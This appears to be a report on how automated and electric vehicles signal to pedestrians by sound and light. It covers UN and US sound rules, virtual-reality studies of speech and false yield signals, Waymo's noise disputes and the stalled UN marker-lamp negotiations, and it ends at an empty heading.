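Electric cars are almost silent at low speed, so regulators require them to make an artificial sound. UNECE's *Regulation No 138* (2017) sets the UN rules, and NHTSA's *Standard No. 141; Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2018), often called FMVSS 141, sets the American ones. Both give sound levels in decibels (dB), a scale on which an increase of 10 sounds roughly twice as loud. The table shows the original UN text and the simpler of two ways to comply with the American standard.

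| | UN Regulation 138 | FMVSS 141 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds covered | Moving, up to 20 km/h | Standstill to about 30 km/h |
| Sound at a standstill | Optional | Required unless the car is in Park |
| Minimum at 10 km/h | 50 dB | 51 dB |
| Minimum at 20 km/h | 56 dB | 57 dB |
| Minimum in reverse | 47 dB | 48 dB |
| Change with speed | Pitch rises by at least 0.8% per km/h | Volume rises by at least 3 dB between standstill and 10 km/h, and again by 20 and 30 km/h |

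The UN requirement stops at 20 km/h because tyres and wind make enough noise above that speed, as Zeus News explains. American regulators evidently judged that pedestrians need the added sound up to a higher speed.

The American and UN rules both address the danger that pedestrians will not hear a car coming. NHTSA's *Laboratory Test Procedure FMVSS 141* traces the American standard to a 2010 law and mentions blind and visually impaired people as those it should especially protect. The required sound changes with the car's speed. As a car slows from 20 to 5 km/h, the UN rule requires at least one tone to fall by about two semitones. A blind pedestrian can hear that the car is slowing, but she can't tell from the tone whether it is slowing for her or for a corner.

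A pedestrian who relies on hearing learns even less from a car once it has stopped. The UN rule allows a stopped car to go silent, so she cannot tell by ear whether it is waiting for her or parked. In the United States, a car in gear must keep making a sound, so she can tell that it is still there and switched on, but not whether it will stay still.

Neither rule gives all cars the same sound. The American standard requires a matching sound only among cars of the same model, year, body type and trim level, so another manufacturer's car can sound completely different. These differences do little harm when the sound means only "a vehicle is here", but they would not work for a message that people have to recognise.

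The UN regulation also leaves room for replacing the hum with other safety measures, such as systems that detect pedestrians. A UN working group had a proposal for non-acoustic alternatives on its agenda in September 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 138 (Quiet Road Transport Vehicles)* (2024). An automated car that reliably brakes for people might not need to hum to avoid hitting them. But a blind pedestrian would then have no way to know the car was there and could not decide for herself when to cross.

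### Tones and speech

An engine-like sound can make a car's behaviour clearer without anyone having to learn a code. *Virtual Urban Field Studies* (2024) describes an experiment by Moore, Currano and Sirkin in which adding a synthetic engine sound to a hybrid automated vehicle made it clearer that the vehicle was going to give way.

Abstract tones are harder to interpret. In a video from *Investigating External Interaction Modality and Design Between Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians* (2021), fast chimes on one note mean "getting ready to cross" and slow chimes on two notes mean "allowed to cross", a code that pedestrians would have to learn. When Dey and colleagues played people a bell in an online study, many found it calm and inviting, but others took it for an urgent warning.

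In *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs* (2026), Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues compared a bell with speech in virtual reality. They asked 25 hearing people and 11 deaf or hard-of-hearing people to cross in front of automated cars in a quiet street (58 dB on average) and in a loud one with a market and a building site (70 dB). Every car that gave way showed a pulsing light and the word "STOPPING", then "STOPPED". In some trials it also rang a bell or said "I'm stopping" and "I'm stopped".

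On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their trust in the car at 3.39 with the display alone, 3.67 with the bell and 3.86 with speech. Noise reduced the benefit of speech more than that of the bell. On a scale from −3 to +3, felt safety fell from 2.00 in the quiet street to 1.24 in the loud one with speech, and from 1.66 to 1.36 with the bell. The sounds had no significant effect on when people stepped into the road.

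*Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a second virtual-reality experiment by the same group, with 16 hearing people and 16 deaf or hard-of-hearing people. The experiment tested three visual displays and a dark one, each with and without speech.

| | Without speech | With speech |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 4.08 |
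| Felt safety (−3 to +3) | 1.17 | 1.68 |
| Usefulness, all displays (−2 to +2) | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Usefulness, dark display only (−2 to +2) | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Time before stepping into the road | No significant effect of speech | |

The visual displays did lead people to cross sooner. Participants stepped into the road after 6.0 to 6.4 seconds when the display was on, compared with 7.1 seconds when it was dark. Timing may explain part of the difference between light and speech, because the light began to pulse as soon as the car slowed, while the voice started 1.5 seconds later and took 1.3 seconds to announce the deceleration. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment with a hidden driver in which people did decide faster when the car announced its intention aloud.

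For people who can see the car, speech mostly adds reassurance. In tests of speech, as in many tests of displays, every car that announced it was stopping did stop.

### Blind, deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians

Sound matters most to people who cannot see the car, but few researchers have tested it with them. Colley and colleagues held a workshop in which blind people and people with low vision preferred speech to other sounds. In their follow-up study in virtual reality, the message "I'm stopping, you can cross" required less mental effort than the word "Cross".

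This is weak evidence for telling blind people to cross. Both messages gave that instruction, but the longer one also described what the car was doing, and that description may be what helped. An instruction is also riskier for a blind pedestrian than for a sighted one, because she cannot look for a car in the next lane and has to listen for it while the first car's message is playing. "I'm stopping" alone would be safer, but someone needs to test it with blind people.

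In the experiment with 32 people, only 9 of the 16 who were deaf or hard of hearing said they could hear the speech. None of the four who used British Sign Language could make out the words by ear, but two of them heard a sound and worked out what it meant when the display showed text at the same time. Another heard nothing while crossing but heard the message when the researchers replayed it through a headset afterwards. Xu and colleagues suspect that concentrating on the road had kept this person from noticing it.

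No single sound worked for everyone. In the loud street, four of the 11 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants heard the bell but not the speech, three heard the speech but not the bell, two heard both, and two heard neither. Three people's hearing aids filtered out the bell as background noise. Hearing aids can also make it harder to tell where a sound comes from, so someone may understand "I'm stopping" but not know which car it came from.

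Blind people found longer messages helpful, but people with hearing loss sometimes caught only part of a phrase. One participant heard "stopped" but missed the announcement that the car was slowing, which did him no harm. Mishearing "not stopping" would be more dangerous, because a person who missed "not" would hear the opposite message. "DON'T WALK" on a display carries the same risk if it is only partly read.

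The main reason to combine light and sound is accessibility, because each group then has a signal it can perceive. The evidence that combinations work better for everyone else is mixed. In an online study by Haimerl and colleagues that included people with intellectual disabilities, sound alone did worse than a visual display or a combination. Dey and colleagues found that combinations were no more effective than a single signal and could overwhelm people. If a vehicle uses both a display and a voice, they should use the same words. In the experiment with 32 people, the display read "SLOWING" while the voice said "I'm deaccelerating", and some participants asked for simpler and more consistent wording.

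### Masking and aiming

A voice that is clear beside the car may be inaudible a short distance away. In open air, sound from a small source falls by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. The speech in the street-noise experiment averaged 65 dB at 2 metres, so it would fall to about 51 dB at 10 metres. Even the quiet street was louder than that, at 58 dB. People can sometimes hear a sound that is quieter than its surroundings, especially if its pitch is different, but several participants could not hear the car until it was close.

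The car could raise the volume of its voice when the street is noisy. The loud street was 12 dB louder than the quiet one, so the voice would have to reach 77 dB at 2 metres to stand out equally well. For comparison, the UN rule limits the hum of an electric car driving forwards to 75 dB. An automatic volume control would avoid needless noise on quiet streets, but it could help only to a limited extent on noisy ones.

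Sound also travels in all directions, so it is more likely than a lamp signal to reach the wrong person. A directional speaker can concentrate sound in a narrow beam, but walls reflect it, and the car can aim it only at people it has detected. A blind pedestrian it missed would not hear the signal.

When several vehicles play spoken messages at once, a listener who hears "I'm stopping" may not know which vehicle it came from. A sighted person can look for the car that is slowing, but a blind person has to locate each voice by ear. Ten equally loud cars also produce 10 dB more than one, which sounds about twice as loud. In both experiments by Xu and colleagues, only one car at a time gave way and played a message, so neither tested simultaneous messages.

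Cars would add fewer voices if they played the message only on approach, and only when somebody is close enough to need it. This restriction suits a statement of intention better than it suits the hum, because the hum also has to reach people the car has not detected.

### Horns, beeps and neighbours

A warning sound can become a nuisance when many vehicles use it in one place, as Waymo found in the summer of 2024. It had programmed its robotaxis to honk when another car reversed towards them at low speed, and they began honking at each other at night as they manoeuvred in a San Francisco parking lot. Neighbours complained, and Waymo changed the software. Honking made sense on a street, where the other driver might be a person who had not looked, but it was useless between two cars of the same fleet, which could have coordinated by radio.

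A dispute in Santa Monica, California, has lasted much longer. It began in November 2024, when Waymo started charging cars at two lots on Broadway, according to *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (Hall, 2026). Residents complained of reversing beeps, humming, flashing lights, traffic and workers' voices at night. One mother told FOX 11 Los Angeles that the noise woke her son two to four nights a week (*Santa Monica calls Waymo charging sites a 'public nuisance'*).

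Waymo says it has updated its software, put up noise barriers and changed how its vehicles behave. It also argues that its operations comply with the city's noise and nuisance standards, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*. In July 2026 a judge nevertheless barred Waymo from using the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial. *Judge Halts Waymo's Overnight Operations* (Casuso, 2026) quotes the judge's finding that both sides had tried to reduce the disturbance but had not done enough to eliminate the nuisance.

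An appeal court suspended the ban, first temporarily in August and then in September for as long as the appeal continues. Hall describes the ruling as overturned, but the order he quotes only pauses it. City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026) had already said that the August decision was only a pause and left the trial judge's findings in place.

The case shows that a sound that is reasonable for a single manoeuvre can be unbearable when a fleet repeats it all night. Because the case concerns more than beeps, it does not show how much reversing sound neighbours would tolerate. FMVSS 141 requires a sound in reverse but does not require a beep, so a car could use something less piercing. The standard also requires a car queuing in gear to hum, but the car could be silent if it shifted into Park.

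Waymo's melody for riders with low vision is easier to justify because it is for one person, who is expecting it. If she starts it from her phone, it does not have to play for anyone else. Several riders might be listening for the same tune outside a busy station, so each should be able to choose her own.

### What a standard would have to fix

A standard would have to specify which messages vehicles may convey by sound, what starts and ends each sound, its volume and pitch, and the hours when it is allowed. The experiments and disputes suggest the following answers.

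| Use | Trigger and end | Loudness and pitch | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | On at low speed and while stopped in gear, whether or not the car has detected anyone | Follows speed, within a minimum and a maximum | All hours on public roads |
| Warning | Starts when a collision threatens and ends when the danger has passed | Loud enough to hear over traffic | All hours, but only for danger |
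| Intention ("stopping") | Starts as the car brakes for someone nearby and continues until she is clear | Adjusts to street noise; the same words as the display | All hours, quieter at night |
| Finding the car | Starts when the rider asks and ends when she opens the door | Quiet, and unlike the other three | All hours, quieter at night |

Pitch needs particular care because many people lose their hearing for high-pitched sounds first. Two participants in the street-noise experiment heard a high-pitched voice and suggested a deeper one. The UN rule for quiet vehicles already requires part of the hum to be at about 1,600 hertz or below, and a standard for spoken messages or chimes could include a similar requirement.

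The Highway Code already forbids drivers in built-up areas to use the horn between 11.30 p.m. and 7 a.m. unless another road user poses a danger. An automated vehicle could follow the same rule if its software can distinguish a dangerous driver from another robotaxi backing into a charging bay.

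## How signals are misread, over-trusted or wrong

People can see or hear a signal clearly and still step into the road at the wrong moment. This can happen in four ways.

In *A Collaborative Crowdsourcing Method for Designing External Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, participants often found the baseline light band unclear and went by the car's movement instead. One said the blue lights "did not give me the feeling that it was safe". People who don't understand a signal tend to hesitate, so an unclear signal probably delays them more than it endangers them.

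A signal is ambiguous when people feel sure what it means but disagree, so someone who picks the wrong meaning has no reason to hesitate. De Winter and Dodou mention the word "GO", which could mean that the pedestrian should go or that the car is about to.

Over-reliance means acting on a signal, even a clear and accurate one, without checking the vehicle's motion or the rest of the traffic. For example, a pedestrian might read "STOPPING" on one car and walk straight into the path of a cyclist.

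A signal is false when it doesn't match what the vehicle does, either because something has failed or because the plan has changed. For example, a car might light its yielding signal for a pedestrian, then lose track of her and drive on.

Teaching people what a signal means makes it clearer, and a common standard would make it less ambiguous. Neither prevents false signals, which do more harm when people understand and trust them.

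### What people do when the signal is false

Three experiments tested how people respond to false signals. *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) used a virtual-reality headset. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) used a room-sized simulator in Leeds where people could walk across a projected road. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* (Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues, 2022) showed people videos on a screen.

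| | Holländer and colleagues | Kaleefathullah and colleagues | Hensch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18, aged 18 to 80; nine of them saw a false signal | 60, aged 18 to 35; 53 in the analysis | 19 aged 23 to 38 and 17 aged 65 to 77 |
| Display | Green walking figure or yellow hand | Pulsing white light band | Cyan light bar, steady or sweeping |
| False signals | One in 12 trials | Two in 50 trials | Six in the last 18 of 36 trials |
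| On the road in front of a moving car | Nobody | 19 of 53 the first time, 5 of 53 the second | Not measured |
| Trust afterwards | Back up in the next trial | Mostly back up in the next trials | Lower; no later measurement |

In the experiment by Holländer and colleagues, the display was correct for the first eight trials, and everybody obeyed it. On the ninth, some participants saw the green figure (cross) on a car that drove on, and others saw the yellow hand (wait) on a car that stopped. All nine participants waited, including those facing a stopped car. They seemed to follow a sensible rule of crossing only when the display and the car's movement agreed.

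Holländer and colleagues still see a risk of over-trust, because trust recovered quickly and only two of the 18 participants said afterwards that the car had behaved unexpectedly. The concern is fair, because a display that was wrong once in twelve encounters would be intolerable on a real street, but nobody in the experiment stepped in front of a moving car.

In Kaleefathullah and colleagues' simulator study, many participants stepped into the road after a car wrongly signalled that it was giving way. The researchers had told them that a lit band on the car meant it was giving way, and in the main trials the signal had been right 18 times in a row. In the 37th trial, the band came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car continued at 48 km/h and reached the crossing point 2.8 seconds later. Most participants had stopped at the edge of the road, and some set off as soon as they saw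 the light. A few noticed their mistake and stepped back. When the car passed, 19 people (36%) were on the road, and it hit those who had walked more than a metre out.

The difference between the two experiments may be due to chance. Only four or five of Holländer and colleagues' participants saw the display invite them to cross in front of a car that kept going. Even if each of them had a 36% chance of stepping out, there would be an 11% to 17% chance that none of them did.

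The experiment shows what young adults may do once they have noticed a signal, understood it and found it reliable, as designers hope they will. The 36% is not an estimate of what would happen on the street, because Kaleefathullah and colleagues had made the band brighter after people overlooked it in pilot tests, and they explained it to participants in advance. They also left out seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that showed no signal and did not stop.

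Average trust fell to about 2 out of 10 during the false signals and recovered almost at once, but participants remained somewhat cautious. They stepped into the road later in the 12 trials after the first false signal than in the 12 before it. At the second false signal, only five people were still on the road when the car passed.

Hensch and colleagues filmed a car approaching at 15 km/h in a car park and asked people to imagine crossing an empty parking space. In some of the trials with false signals, the sweeping light meant that they could cross, but the car drove straight past the space. In the others, the light stayed steady while the car turned into the space. Trust, rated from 1 to 7, rose from 4.8 to 5.3 after 18 correct trials and fell to 4.0 after the block that included false signals.

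The older group trusted the display more throughout, averaging 5.2 against the younger group's 4.3, and their ratings of its usefulness fell less after the malfunctions. Hensch and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to over-rely on the display, which would be worrying because older people take longer to react and move out of the way. However, the drop in trust did not differ significantly between the age groups, and people can rate a display highly and still watch the car. Nobody has shown that older pedestrians are more likely to step out at a false signal.

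### When the car is slowing for something else

A signal can describe a car's movement correctly and still mislead a pedestrian about what the car will do next. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues tested this with 30 people in virtual reality in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (2024). A car approached at 48 km/h and began to brake 40 metres away. In 80% of the trials it stopped for the participant. In the rest it was slowing to join a queue at a red light further on, and the reported braking implies it would still have been travelling at about 27 km/h when it passed the participant.

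As the car began to brake, it flashed its headlamps, showed a slowly pulsing cyan band or gave no signal. Nobody had explained the signals to the participants. Many of them crossed immediately, while the car was still about 40 metres away, so the most informative trials are those in which people watched the car slow down before crossing. The table shows how often people crossed while the car was between 39 and 6 metres away.

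| Signal | Car stopping for the pedestrian | Car slowing for the queue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% |
| Pulsing cyan band | 21% | 7% |
| Flashing headlamps | 34% | 17% |

Participants did use the car's movement. They crossed about twice as often or more when it was stopping for them, even though after one second of braking its speed differed by only about 3 km/h from that of a car that wasn't stopping. But the headlamp flash made them more willing to cross whether or not the car was stopping, and it led to more collisions than the cyan band. British drivers often flash their headlamps to let somebody go, despite what The Highway Code says, and participants evidently understood the flash that way.

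People respond to familiar signals without training, which is a reason to reuse them, but they also respond when a signal means something slightly different from what they are used to.

### What people learn from repeated encounters

People learn to rely on a signal that is repeatedly right. In a study by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, participants stepped out sooner as they gained experience with the light band. Hensch and colleagues cite a video study by Faas and colleagues in which trust grew steadily over three sessions in three weeks.

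People can also learn caution. Participants in the traffic-light experiment relied less on the signals alone as the trials went on. But they had many chances to learn, because one signal in five accompanied a car that was not stopping for them. In Kaleefathullah and colleagues' experiment, by comparison, two of the 26 lit signals were false.

On the street, errors ought to be much rarer. Suppose that one signal in 10,000 is false and that a pedestrian meets five signalling cars a day. She would see a false signal once every five and a half years on average, so she would learn from experience to trust the signal and almost never check it. Holländer and colleagues and Kaleefathullah and colleagues both recommend educating the public. Education may help people understand a signal, but it is hard to keep them watching for an error they have never seen.

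Another idea is for the car to show how confident it is in its decisions. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) describes a virtual-reality experiment with 26 people in which the car showed either high or low confidence in its decision to give way. Pedestrians get more information this way, but they have to decide how much confidence is enough to cross. It would be simpler for an uncertain car to slow down and show no signal until it was certain.

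### Whether differences between manufacturers confuse people

A common argument for a standard is that pedestrians will be confused if every manufacturer uses its own signals. Holländer and colleagues argue that differing displays could make traffic drastically more complex for pedestrians, and recommend that developers agree on a common design. Their experiment didn't test whether differing displays have this effect, because every participant saw the same display on the same car.

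A direct test would show people several manufacturers' signal designs in the same traffic. De Winter and Dodou wrote in 2022 that nobody seemed to have studied even two automated vehicles signalling to one pedestrian. Researchers have since done so, but to answer a different question.

The nearest real-world test of conflicting designs is *Allusion 2* (Rossi-Alvarez, Klauer and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used Ford and Daimler vehicles on a test road in Virginia, with the drivers hidden in seat costumes. The light bars did not affect people's willingness to cross. Participants found it hard to concentrate on a display when several vehicles competed for their attention, and typically watched the nearest vehicle that threatened their path. The researchers compared colours and numbers of messages, but did not set out to test whether conflicting designs cause mistakes.

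Wilbrink and Oehl, in *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles*, had 40 people cross a virtual shared space with automated vehicles approaching from both sides. Sometimes only one of the vehicles gave way. People started crossing sooner and understood the vehicles better with a light band that pulsed to signal yielding than with no display. The type of display was the same for the whole trial, so the result is evidence that a shared signal can work with two vehicles, but it doesn't show how much worse two different signals would be.

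Other experiments mixed cars with and without displays. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises one by Bindschädel and colleagues, in which 51 people in virtual reality crossed more cautiously in front of cars without a display when other cars had one. Mahadevan and colleagues found the same caution, which slows pedestrians but is hardly confusion.

Surveys that ask people to rate dozens of designs one after another don't show whether the lack of a standard causes confusion either. They can show that many designs are unclear, but a pedestrian might be just as puzzled if every car carried the same unclear design. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* also warns of sensory overload where many displays signal at once, which could happen even if the displays were identical.

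The best indirect evidence comes from the flashing headlamps, where people applied a meaning they had learned elsewhere to a car that was doing something else. The same could happen if one manufacturer used an inward-moving light for "I am giving way" and another used it for "I am about to move". Designers have already proposed both uses. Differences in appearance alone are probably less harmful. American drivers have to recognise both red and amber indicators, but a flashing lamp on the left means the same thing in either colour.

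An experiment could test whether learning one maker's signal leads people to misread another's. Participants would learn the first maker's signal over several weeks and then encounter a second maker's car. For one group, the second car would use the same signal; for another, a different-looking signal with the same meaning; and for a third, the same-looking signal with the opposite meaning. If only the third group stepped out at the wrong moment, a standard would need to fix what signals mean but could leave manufacturers more freedom over how they look.

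No crash appears to have been traced to differences between manufacturers' signals. This is weak evidence that the differences are safe, because few vehicles carry such signals, and to trace a crash to them an investigator would need to know what the display showed and how the pedestrian understood it. The claim that differing signals cause confusion is plausible but untested.

### When the signal should start

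A signal for "I am stopping" should come on only after the car has begun to brake. Kaleefathullah and colleagues switched the light on one second before braking for half the participants and one second after for the other half. Participants crossed sooner with the early light, so a rule that requires braking first would lose some of the display's benefit.

The experiment does not show that a later light makes people more careful. At the first false signal, 10 of the 28 people who were used to the early light were on the road, as were 9 of the 25 who were used to the late one. At the second false signal, five people were on the road, all from the late group. The researchers suggest that people with the early light had learned to wait and see whether the car would slow down, while those with the late light had less time to do so.

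The better reason for the rule is that it prevents some false signals altogether. If the light can come on only while the electronics measure deceleration, a car that continues at 48 km/h cannot show it. This would make the signal nearly as hard to fake as a brake lamp.

Braking alone is not enough, because the car may be slowing for a queue beyond the pedestrian. The system should also check that it will stop before it reaches her. A car travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. If the pedestrian's path is a distance *d* ahead and the car should leave a margin *m*, the light may come on only if

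*v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d* − *m*.

In the traffic-light experiment, the speed *v* was 13.4 metres per second and the distance *d* was 40 metres, which left 37 metres for stopping after a 3-metre margin. The car that stopped for the pedestrian braked at 2.43 metres per second squared and needed 37 metres to stop, so its light could come on. The car joining the queue braked at 1.52 metres per second squared and needed 59 metres, so its light would have stayed off.

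At walking pace, the rule leaves almost no time for a warning, so the signal's main use at that speed is to show that the car will stay stopped.

### How to withdraw a yield

Suppose a car travelling at 48 km/h starts braking for a pedestrian 43 metres away, at a rate that would stop it 3 metres short of her path. These figures match one of the braking patterns in Kaleefathullah and colleagues' experiment. The road is a single lane 4.2 metres wide, and she walks at 1.4 metres per second. After three seconds, the car's sensors lose track of her. The table compares a car that then stops yielding with one that keeps braking to a halt.

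| Time | Car that withdraws its yield | Car that completes the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 48 km/h, 43 m away; starts to brake | The same |
| 1 s | 40 km/h, 31 m away; the light comes on | The same |
| 2 s | 32 km/h, 21 m away; she steps off the kerb | The same |
| 3 s | 24 km/h, 13 m away; the light goes out and the car stops braking; she is 1.4 m into the road | 24 km/h, 13 m away; the light stays on and the car keeps braking |
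| 4 s | 24 km/h, 6 m away; she has seen the light go out and stopped in the car's path | 16 km/h, 7 m away; she is 2.8 m into the road |
| 5 s | The car has just reached her | 8 km/h, 4 m away; she is across |
| 6 s | | Stationary, 3 m from her path; the light is still on |

If she had kept walking when the light went out, she would have cleared the first car's path with about 0.7 seconds to spare. Withdrawing the signal made matters worse by prompting her to stop in the most dangerous place. Emergency braking after four seconds could still have saved her on a dry road if the sensors had detected her again.

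A protocol should treat a light that signals yielding as a commitment to stop. Once the light is on, the car should complete the stop, even if it no longer detects the pedestrian or no longer predicts that she will cross. At worst, this delays the passengers by a few seconds. If the car then detects that it cannot stop in time, on ice for example, it should turn the light off at once, sound the horn and keep braking as hard as it can.

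After the stop, the light should go out long enough before the car moves off for anyone who has just stepped out to get clear. In this example, the far side of the car is about 3 metres from the kerb. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second needs just over two seconds to get past it, and someone walking at 0.8 metres per second needs almost four. A four-second pause would cover both, and the car should wait longer if it detects anyone still in front of it. A shorter pause might be enough for a narrow vehicle, but it should still be based on slow walkers rather than average ones.

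### What should appear when something fails

The most dangerous failure is a light that stays on when the car is no longer yielding. If a computer crash froze the display, the car could drive on while still showing "I am stopping". To prevent this, the lamp should switch itself off if the driving system stops confirming the signal. If it did so within 0.2 seconds of the last confirmation, a car at 48 km/h would travel less than 3 metres before the outdated signal disappeared.

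A dark display is as ambiguous as an unlit marker lamp. A symbol for "display out of order" would not help much, since few people would see it often enough to learn it. The car should instead drive so that nobody depends on the light, braking as early and as visibly when the light is broken as when it works.

If the driving system fails and the car stops in the road, it should switch off the yielding signal and turn on its hazard lamps, which people already understand and which don't signal that it's safe to cross.

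## Why no common standard has been agreed

The record of the UN negotiations suggests that there is no common standard because governments have never agreed that automated vehicles need a new signal. Inconclusive research, slow institutions and commercial interests have also delayed agreement to some extent. None of the current drafts contains a rule for when a yielding signal starts and ends, and such a rule would protect pedestrians only if every manufacturer followed it.

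### Research that is hard to add up

Researchers have published steadily on the subject. Tran and colleagues counted about 90 to 100 new publications in most years from 2019 to 2024, and 55 of the 620 they reviewed were themselves reviews or taxonomies.

They decided against pooling the results in a meta-analysis, partly because researchers use the same name for different measurements. Loew and colleagues, for example, timed pedestrians from when the car began to brake, while Sun and colleagues timed them from when they first looked at the car. Averaging the time saved by the displays in these studies would therefore be meaningless. Some papers also don't report the size of the effect, so their results can't be pooled.

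Virtual-reality studies tend to find clear benefits, while studies with physical prototypes and hidden drivers give mixed results, according to a review by Rouchitsas and Alm that Tran and colleagues cite. This may be partly because a person in a headset has little to look at except the car and its display. The studies also use different measures. Much of the most convincing evidence comes from reaction times and accuracy in the laboratory, whereas studies in real traffic often rely on ratings. If a display does well in virtual reality and poorly on the street, it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the traffic or from the way the study measured the effect.

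Few papers address the questions a regulator would need to answer. Of the 563 papers mainly about external interfaces, 14 deal with malfunctions, misleading signals and over-trust, 13 with familiarity and repeated exposure, and 10 with real deployments or tests on the road.

Kaß and colleagues proposed a common test procedure in 2020 to make results comparable. Researchers would select the encounters in which the interface is supposed to help, then record what people do and how they rate it to test whether it is effective, efficient and satisfying. If researchers used the procedure widely, they could at least rank designs against each other and against no display. Someone would still have to decide how large a benefit justifies a signal that everyone must learn.

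Existing signals vary widely and sometimes contradict each other, so in 2023 Wilbrink and colleagues published 17 design principles, which are rules of thumb for how a vehicle should communicate and in which situations. They may help designers avoid mistakes, but two manufacturers could probably follow all 17 and still fit different lights. A regulation has to specify details such as the light's colour, its position and when it comes on.

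Weak evidence better explains why no regulator has drafted a yielding signal than why the marker lamp has been delayed. Research on the lamp's colour is also sparse, but all three drafts specify blue-green, so regulators seem willing to act on thin evidence once they want a lamp.

### Seven years at the United Nations

The UN task force on signals for automated vehicles began by asking whether safety requires these vehicles to show their status and next action and, if so, whether they should use light, sound or both. According to UNECE's *AVSR Task Force status report* (2019), by April 2019 neither the task force nor the working party on lighting to which it reports had been able to say whether safety requires such signals.

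In June 2019 the task force told the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the lighting group's parent body, that the first question was outside its mandate. It preferred visible signals on the second question, but recognised that someone would also have to address the needs of people with impaired vision.

UNECE's *GRE Task Force on Automated/Autonomous Vehicle Signalling Requirements* (2019) records wide disagreement among the delegates. France and Japan wanted special signals for safety, public acceptance and dealings with the police. The EU representative asked for evidence that automated vehicles without such signals were a risk. Finland wanted any signal to be as simple as possible. OICA, the international association of carmakers, warned that people might misuse the signals and that drivers of ordinary cars might behave differently around vehicles displaying them. The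 chair suggested asking the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, which deals with traffic rules.

The delegates reached a compromise, described in UNECE's *GRVA Recommendations on ADS External Light-Signalling* (2022). A UN expert group on automated vehicles did not recommend requiring any lamps beyond those on ordinary vehicles, but it did recommend uniform specifications for a status lamp, for countries that might want to mandate one. The World Forum endorsed the recommendations in November 2022, despite OICA's concern about leaving each country to mandate, allow or forbid the lamp. Engineers could then design a lamp even though there was no agreement that vehicles needed one.

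The disagreement returned in October 2023, when experts from Germany and OICA showed the lighting group a test car with turquoise lamps. According to UNECE's *AVSR task force demonstration of ADS marker lamps* (2023), the French expert welcomed the lamps as a "soft way" to introduce a status signal. The British expert saw no benefit and thought the public could react unexpectedly. He suggested radio links between vehicles and with roadside equipment instead, which would not reach most pedestrians.

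A year later the group received the first technical specifications, GTB's *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp (ADS ML)* (2024). UNECE's *ADS vehicle marker lamps* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Japan presented a survey of drivers in four countries, and the chair encouraged the task force to draft a separate UN regulation. That October, according to UNECE, Japan pressed for the lamp regulation to be ready by mid-2026, when the UN expected to finish its regulation on automated driving systems.

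The lighting group can agree on changes when nobody disputes the need for them. GlobalAutoRegs reports that at the same October session, the group adopted amendments to UN Regulations 45 and 48 to accommodate automated driving systems. Those amendments adapt existing equipment rules, so the delegates did not have to decide whether the public should learn a new signal.

The lamp regulation missed Japan's target. In April 2026, UNECE's *Status Report* still listed basic questions as open, such as whether the lamps could pulse, whether rear lamps should be compulsory, and whether the rules should cover farm vehicles and trucks driving in convoy. The task force had to submit any official document for the October session by 27 July, according to UNECE's *Lighting and Light-signalling* (2026). On 16 July it was still asking governments which existing lamps a marker lamp could replace, according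 to UNECE's *AV signalling* (2026).

Meanwhile the draft became less demanding. The specifications that GTB circulated in June made front and rear lamps mandatory. In August the task force's chair proposed a footnote allowing any country to prohibit the lamps, and by September GTB's draft covered them only "if fitted", which in effect repeated the 2022 compromise.

The lighting group met from 20 to 23 October 2026, the same week that China and the United States published their drafts, and received only a first draft. Japan wanted to finish it without delay, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about the turquoise colour and suggested consulting the road-safety forum, much as the World Forum's chair had seven years earlier. The lighting group's chair asked the task force to prepare an official document for the next session. That session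 is in April 2027 (UNECE, 2026), so the UN cannot adopt a lamp regulation before then.

### The Vienna Convention and other limits

The task force must also check whether the lamps are compatible with the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty signed in Vienna to make traffic rules more uniform between countries. The treaty took more than eight years to come into force and is slow to amend. In 2009 UNECE explained that vehicle regulations changed quickly while the treaty did not, so the treaty's technical annex was often out of date. As a result, drivers were occasionally fined abroad.

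Some amendments are very small. The *Amendment proposal to the Convention on Road Traffic (1968)* would require drivers in a lit tunnel to "ensure" that their headlamps are on, whereas the existing text requires drivers to switch them on. The change matters for cars that control their own headlamps.

Japan gave the task force its views on compliance with the Convention in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the question was still open in April. It may be easier to settle than it looks, because equipment that meets UN vehicle regulations has counted as meeting the Convention's technical annex since an amendment took effect in 2016. A UN regulation on marker lamps could therefore remove much of the conflict. The details still need care because of the Convention, but it doesn't explain the disagreement over whether automated vehicles need signals at all.

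Other bodies are addressing different vehicles and messages. BSI's *road vehicles ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication from automated vehicles* covers only vehicles that always drive themselves, at Level 4 or 5, and assumes they will look distinctive. It excludes Level 3 saloons, which look ordinary and would benefit most from a marker lamp.

Research and proposed rules in different countries also conflict. Participants in a Korean government project rated cyan text higher than symbols, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but China's draft would ban most text on lamps. During the Korean research, the share of people who trusted automated vehicles rose from 24.0% to 41.5%.

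### What manufacturers gain and lose

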